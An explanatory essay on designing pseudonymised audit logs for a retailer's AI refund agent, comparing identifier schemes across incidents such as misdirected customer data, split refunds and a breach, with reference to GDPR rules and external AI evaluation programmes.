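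On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

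OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also finds that the pilot falls short of the promise, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do.

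On-site access lets an organisation redact the report instead of the evidence. The retailer's auditor could read Brandt's whole message on a company computer and check whether the agent invented the damage, without taking a copy out of the building. The auditor could then publish the finding without mentioning Brandt or the hospital. But the retailer could also use its right to redact to hide an embarrassing result, so the auditor should have the same right as METR to say that the report was redacted and whether its conclusions depend on the redactions.

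### Supervising the reviewers

A reviewer who can look up a suspicious refund can just as easily look up a neighbour. The retailer should therefore keep a separate log, which reviewers cannot edit, of every search they make and every record they open, with the reviewer, the time and a case number. If a language model reviews the audit log, the retailer should track its searches and the records it opens in the same way.

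Someone who is not a reviewer then has to check these entries. Suppose reviewers open 300 records in a month, 15 of them without a good reason. A random check of 20 entries has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 15, and a check of 60 has about a 97% chance. Software can check all 300 for simpler signs, such as a missing case number.

Because the access log shows whom the retailer suspects, it should use pseudonyms for the customers and employees under review. Customers may have a right to see part of the log. In 2023 the CJEU ruled on a request by a customer and former employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S who wanted to know who had looked at his data. It held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches. He could get the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the employees' rights did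 not outweigh his.

A reviewer's permission to re-identify people should end when the case closes. The retailer can grant it for 14 days at a time, require a reason for each renewal, and delete names from the case file once they are no longer needed. If the retailer creates pseudonyms with a new key for each audit, an auditor who kept last year's extract cannot match its pseudonyms with this year's.

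Employees also need protection from reviews that have nothing to do with misconduct. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a case about a company that had read an employee's messages, the European Court of Human Rights said that national courts assessing workplace monitoring should ask, among other things, whether the employer warned staff beforehand, whether it had a legitimate reason, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The GDPR lets EU countries add their own employment rules. In Germany, for example, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

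The retailer should write down which searches it allows and build the limits into the software. A reviewer could search for employees who repeatedly send refunds to the same customer, but could not rank Moreau and the others by speed or list their breaks. Reviewers deserve the same protection, so the retailer should use their access records to investigate misuse, not to measure how many cases each reviewer closes.

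## Choosing a scheme by the reviews it allows

A reviewer asks for a person's name only after noticing that something is wrong, and a key holder can provide it only if the log contains a pseudonym to look up. Both steps depend on how the retailer treats the identifiers in its log. It could keep them raw, replace them with plain hashes or random tokens, or use keyed hashes with one key for the whole log, one for each month or one for each execution. It could also delete them, keep only comparison facts, or keep only counts.

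The comparison below makes these assumptions:

- The retailer treats every copy of an identifier the same way, including order numbers and names in messages. A readable order number would link all refunds for that order even if the customer's name were hidden.
- Except with counts only, the log also keeps times, amounts, agent versions, job roles and the order of the steps.
- The log with comparison facts has no messages or pseudonyms, and each fact concerns a single execution.
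- The retailer has its customer and staff lists, but no second copy of the log.

### One customer receives another's records

Moreau asks the agent to e-mail Brandt the details of order 88213. The agent opens order 88231 instead and sends Brandt another customer's name, address and purchases.

The reviewer has to compare the customer in the request, the owner of the record and the recipient of the e-mail. The recipient needs a separate check because a wrong record can also change who receives the message. In nine executions of the language-model test by Xu and colleagues, the model retrieved only another customer's records, and in four of those it addressed its notification to that other customer. At the retailer, such an e-mail would have gone to the rightful owner of the data.

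With raw identifiers, the reviewer sees both names and can finish the review alone. With plain hashes, random tokens or any of the three kinds of keyed hash, the reviewer can still establish the mistake, because the requester and the recipient have the same code and the owner has a different one. But telling the owner that Brandt has their address requires the owner's name. The key holder can look up the name from the owner's code, or, with plain hashes, anyone with the customer list can.

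Comparison facts also show the mistake, since the log records that the order belonged to neither the requester nor the recipient. But the key holder has no code to look up, so nobody can find the owner from the log. If the retailer deleted the identifiers, the reviewer sees only that the agent opened an order and sent an e-mail, both without an error. If the retailer kept only counts, the e-mail just adds one to the day's total. The key holder can't continue the review in either case.

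### Four refunds below the approval limit

An employee wants to refund €720 to a friend who has returned nothing. Refunds above €200 need a supervisor's approval, so the employee has the agent issue four refunds of €180, on 12, 19 and 26 November and 3 December.

| Scheme | What the reviewer sees | Can the key holder continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw identifiers | Both names and all four refunds | Not needed |
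| Plain hashes | The same two codes four times | Not needed; anyone with the staff and customer lists can find the names |
| One key | The same two codes four times | Yes, by naming both people |
| Monthly key | Three refunds between one pair, and one between an apparently new pair | Yes, by connecting the months |
| Key per execution | Four unrelated refunds | Yes, by recomputing the pseudonyms |
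| Random tokens | The same two codes four times | Yes, by naming both people |
| Deleted identifiers | Four refunds with nobody attached | No |
| Comparison facts | Four refunds that each obeyed the rules | No |
| Counts only | Slightly more refunds between €150 and €200 | No |

The monthly key happens to work fairly well here because the three November refunds already add up to €540. But an employee who made one refund on 30 November and another on 1 December would go unnoticed.

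If each execution has its own key, the key holder derives the key for each refund, computes every customer's pseudonym under it and looks for the one that appears in the record. The retailer pays about 35,000 refunds in three weeks, so this search takes about 1.75 billion keyed hashes, which an RTX 5090 can compute in under a second. The key holder also learns who received each refund.

A narrower search is better. The reviewer could select the refunds between €150 and €200, and the key holder could return them with temporary codes that match only within that batch. The request has to cover the whole batch, because checking 1,000 refunds two at a time could take up to 499,500 questions. The *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) describes a similar method called partial linking, which checks whether suspicious messages from vehicles using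 pseudonyms come from the same sender. At the retailer, none of the four refunds looks suspicious alone, so the key holder should run the search on a schedule instead of waiting for a request.

An older method lets the auditor find such patterns without the key holder. *PEEPLL* (Zimmer, Petersen and colleagues, 2019) summarises a system by Biskup and Flegel that gives each event a new pseudonym, which is also a share of a longer-lasting one. Once the number of events about one person exceeds a threshold, the auditor can combine the shares and recover the lasting pseudonym. With a threshold of three, the auditor could link all the friend's refunds after the fourth. The auditor would still miss an employee who stopped at three, and an honest customer with four refunds would lose some privacy.

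### Sixty customers in an attachment

The agent asks a courier about a damaged parcel and attaches a list of all 60 parcels damaged that week, with the customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Under the GDPR, the retailer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of such a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to the customers is high, the retailer must also tell them without undue delay.

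With raw identifiers, the reviewer has the list of people to contact. With plain hashes, the retailer can hash its customer list and match the results against the log. With tokens or any kind of keyed hash, the reviewer sees only 60 codes, and the key holder turns them into names. ENISA cites breach notification as a reason why organisations that use pseudonyms need a way to reverse them. The EDPB's (2025) plain-language summary of its pseudonymisation guidelines describes a medical research system in which a trust centre reverses the pseudonyms and the hospital that supplied the data contacts the patients.

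This works only if the logging software records the owner of every row that leaves the company. If it records only a digest of the attachment, the key holder has nothing to look up under any scheme.

Comparison facts can show that data about 60 people went to someone outside the company, but not which people. If the retailer had deleted the identifiers, it might know that an attachment went out, but it would have to warn all 50,000 customers to be sure of reaching the 60 affected. Counts might show only one more e-mail to a courier, which would look normal because couriers regularly receive e-mails.

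### Nine schemes compared

In the first eight columns, "yes" means a reviewer can complete the task from the log, with the customer and staff lists if necessary. In the last two, it means someone without the key can use the attack to identify people.

| Scheme | 1. Which agent acted | 2. Who authorised it | 3. Order of steps | 4. Right person's data | 5. Recurrence | 6. Content | 7. Whom to notify | 8. Complete and unaltered | Dictionary attack | Linkage |
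|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw identifiers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain hashes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One key | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | only with the key holder | yes | only with the key holder | yes |
| Monthly key | yes | yes | yes | yes | only with the key holder | yes | only with the key holder | yes | only with the key holder | yes |
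| Key per execution | yes | yes | yes | yes | only with the key holder | yes | only with the key holder | yes | only with the key holder | yes |
| Random tokens | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | only with the key holder | yes | only with the key holder | yes |
| Deleted identifiers | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Comparison facts | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
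| Counts only | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Plain hashes work as well as raw identifiers in every review because they hide so little. A thief can identify customers with a dictionary attack, and the retailer can use the same attack to find out whom to notify. Raw identifiers protect customers less, since a thief can read them directly.

A "yes" for authorisation means that a reviewer can check the approval, but not necessarily learn the supervisor's name. If someone has to question the supervisor, the key holder can supply the name under a keyed scheme, but nobody can recover it from comparison facts.

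Random tokens get "only with the key holder" instead of "no" for dictionary attacks because someone who can query the token service can still collect everyone's tokens.

Even after deleting identifiers, the retailer may be able to notify some people by matching times and amounts with the payment system, which is a linkage attack on its own log. This could identify the customer who received a refund, but not the 60 people in the attachment, because no payment corresponds to that e-mail. Deleting identifiers works with a tamper-evident log only if the software removes them before it computes the record's hash.

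Counts can match the payment system's totals because two errors cancel out, so a match doesn't prove that a log is complete. The "no" for linkage holds only if the retailer has merged small groups or added enough noise.

Reviews that depend on the key holder can become impossible after a time. *PEEPLL*, a pseudonym system for security logs and medical records, changes all pseudonyms at the start of each period, and the service that issues them deletes its lookup table. The old records can then no longer be linked to names, so the answer for them changes from "with the key holder" to "no". Zimmer and colleagues also propose replacing a pseudonym after a set number of uses, which would limit how much of the history of a customer with many refunds is recorded under one pseudonym.

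#### How much one linkage reveals

Eight schemes are open to linkage because their records keep times and amounts, but how much one match exposes depends on the pseudonym scope. With one key or lasting tokens, a match exposes all of a person's refunds. With a monthly key, it exposes a month's refunds, and with a new key for each execution, it usually exposes a single refund.

A test on search records supports the last point, though people's searches differ from refunds. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) examines search histories cut into short sessions. The testers correctly attributed a median of one session to each person they successfully matched. The mean was 2.4, so some matches revealed more than one session.

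Lasting pseudonyms also reveal how often each person appears. ENISA points out that an attacker can use these frequencies without access to the pseudonymisation function. A colleague who knows that Moreau handles more refunds than anyone else can look for the most common employee code.

### A layered log for the retailer

No single scheme in the table suits the retailer, but it can treat each part of a record differently. It leaves the agent's details readable, replaces people's identifiers with keyed pseudonyms, encrypts the content separately and computes comparison facts when it writes the record.

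PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* lists three kinds of pseudonym in the EDPB's draft: person pseudonyms that stay the same, relationship pseudonyms that vary by context, and transaction pseudonyms that change with each interaction. The retailer can adapt all three by giving each employee a code for the month, each customer a code for the execution, and each employee-customer pair a code for the year. The software computes the pair code as a keyed hash of both internal numbers together.

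The second refund to the employee's friend would then look like this.

| Part of the record | Value on 19 November | Who can read the original |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and step | refund-agent 3.2, execution 61f0, step 4 | Reviewer |
| Employee | 9b42 | Key holder |
| Customer and order | d17e and 20c3 | Key holder |
| Pair code | 6ac8 | Key holder |
| Amount | €180 | Reviewer |
| Comparison facts | Order belongs to customer: yes. This pair's refunds exceed €200 in 30 days: yes. Supervisor approved: no. | Reviewer |
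| Data sent outside | None | Reviewer |
| Messages and tool results | Encrypted | Someone approved to read this case |

The pair code lets a reviewer find every refund from one employee to one customer without linking either person's other refunds. It rarely connects the refunds of honest customers. If each customer had three refunds a year from randomly chosen staff, about 0.75% of customers (375 people) would get the same employee twice.

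Tests by Zhu and Pu support leaving the agent's details readable. In simulated failures, language models found the faulty step in 86% to 100% of cases when they saw the names of components and events, the agent's decisions, the records those decisions referred to and the final check. Without the names, they found it in only 6% to 62%. When Zhu and Pu removed only the tool inputs, results and similar content from the complete traces, the models found the step in 81% to 100% of cases. The retailer can therefore probably encrypt most content without hiding where an error began, provided each step still records a code for the order the agent chose.

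The layered log handles all three incidents. When the agent opens the wrong order for Brandt, the software immediately records that the order does not belong to the requesting customer, and it could stop the e-mail. It flags the split refunds when their total reaches €360 on 19 November, two weeks before the last payment. For the attachment, it records the courier's company name, the types of data and 60 customer codes. To find the 60 names, the key holder needs only one execution key and computes a pseudonym for each of the 50,000 customers, which takes almost no time.

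### What the design costs

The software can calculate 30-day totals only if it knows who received each refund, so it needs a private table of recent refunds with real customer and employee numbers. A thief who copied this table could identify people without the key. The table should be kept in the same protected service as the keys, and the software should delete each entry after 30 days.

Programmers have to write and test every comparison, and each fact needs a version number so that a reviewer knows which rule produced it. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the software can decrypt a random sample of payloads and recompute the facts. If 1% of the facts are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong fact.

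The retailer also has to manage keys for employees, executions, pairs and payloads, and keep someone available to approve urgent requests. The 72-hour limit for reporting a breach includes weekends, so a notification could be late if the only person who can approve the use of a key is on holiday.

The layers don't prevent linkage. The retailer's own record keeps the exact time and amount so reviewers can compare it with the payment system. An outside auditor's extract should give only the day and an amount band, and leave out the pair code unless the audit concerns repeat refunds.

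### Mistakes the layered log misses

The most serious gap is that reviewers can't make a comparison that nobody thought to compute before the payloads were deleted. An employee could send refunds to four customer accounts that all pay out to the same bank card. Each account would have its own pair code and a total below €200, so every fact would look normal. Once the retailer deletes the payloads after three months, nobody can compare the cards from the log. A keyed pseudonym for the card would have preserved the evidence, but it would also have linked the honest refunds of couples who share a card.

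Two employees who take turns refunding the same friend would also escape detection, because each employee's refunds would carry a different pair code. The key holder could find them by searching for customers with high refund totals across all staff, but only if someone thought to make that comparison too.

The facts can also be wrong about the person using an account, even when they are correct about the account itself. If someone logs in with Brandt's stolen password, the software will still identify the order as belonging to the requesting customer.

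An agent can send data to the wrong person without a lookup that the software could check. Nian and colleagues note that an agent whose users share stored data can reuse one user's data for another without any attack. If the refund agent reuses an address from an earlier conversation in a message to Brandt, it opens no record, so the software has no record owner to check. A detector might find the address in the message, but it would also have to work out whose it is.

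Mrs Lind still has no code in this log. If the agent forwards Brandt's message to the courier, someone has to decrypt and read the message to find out that Mrs Lind should be told. If the courier copies the message into its own system, the retailer's log cannot show who reads it there.
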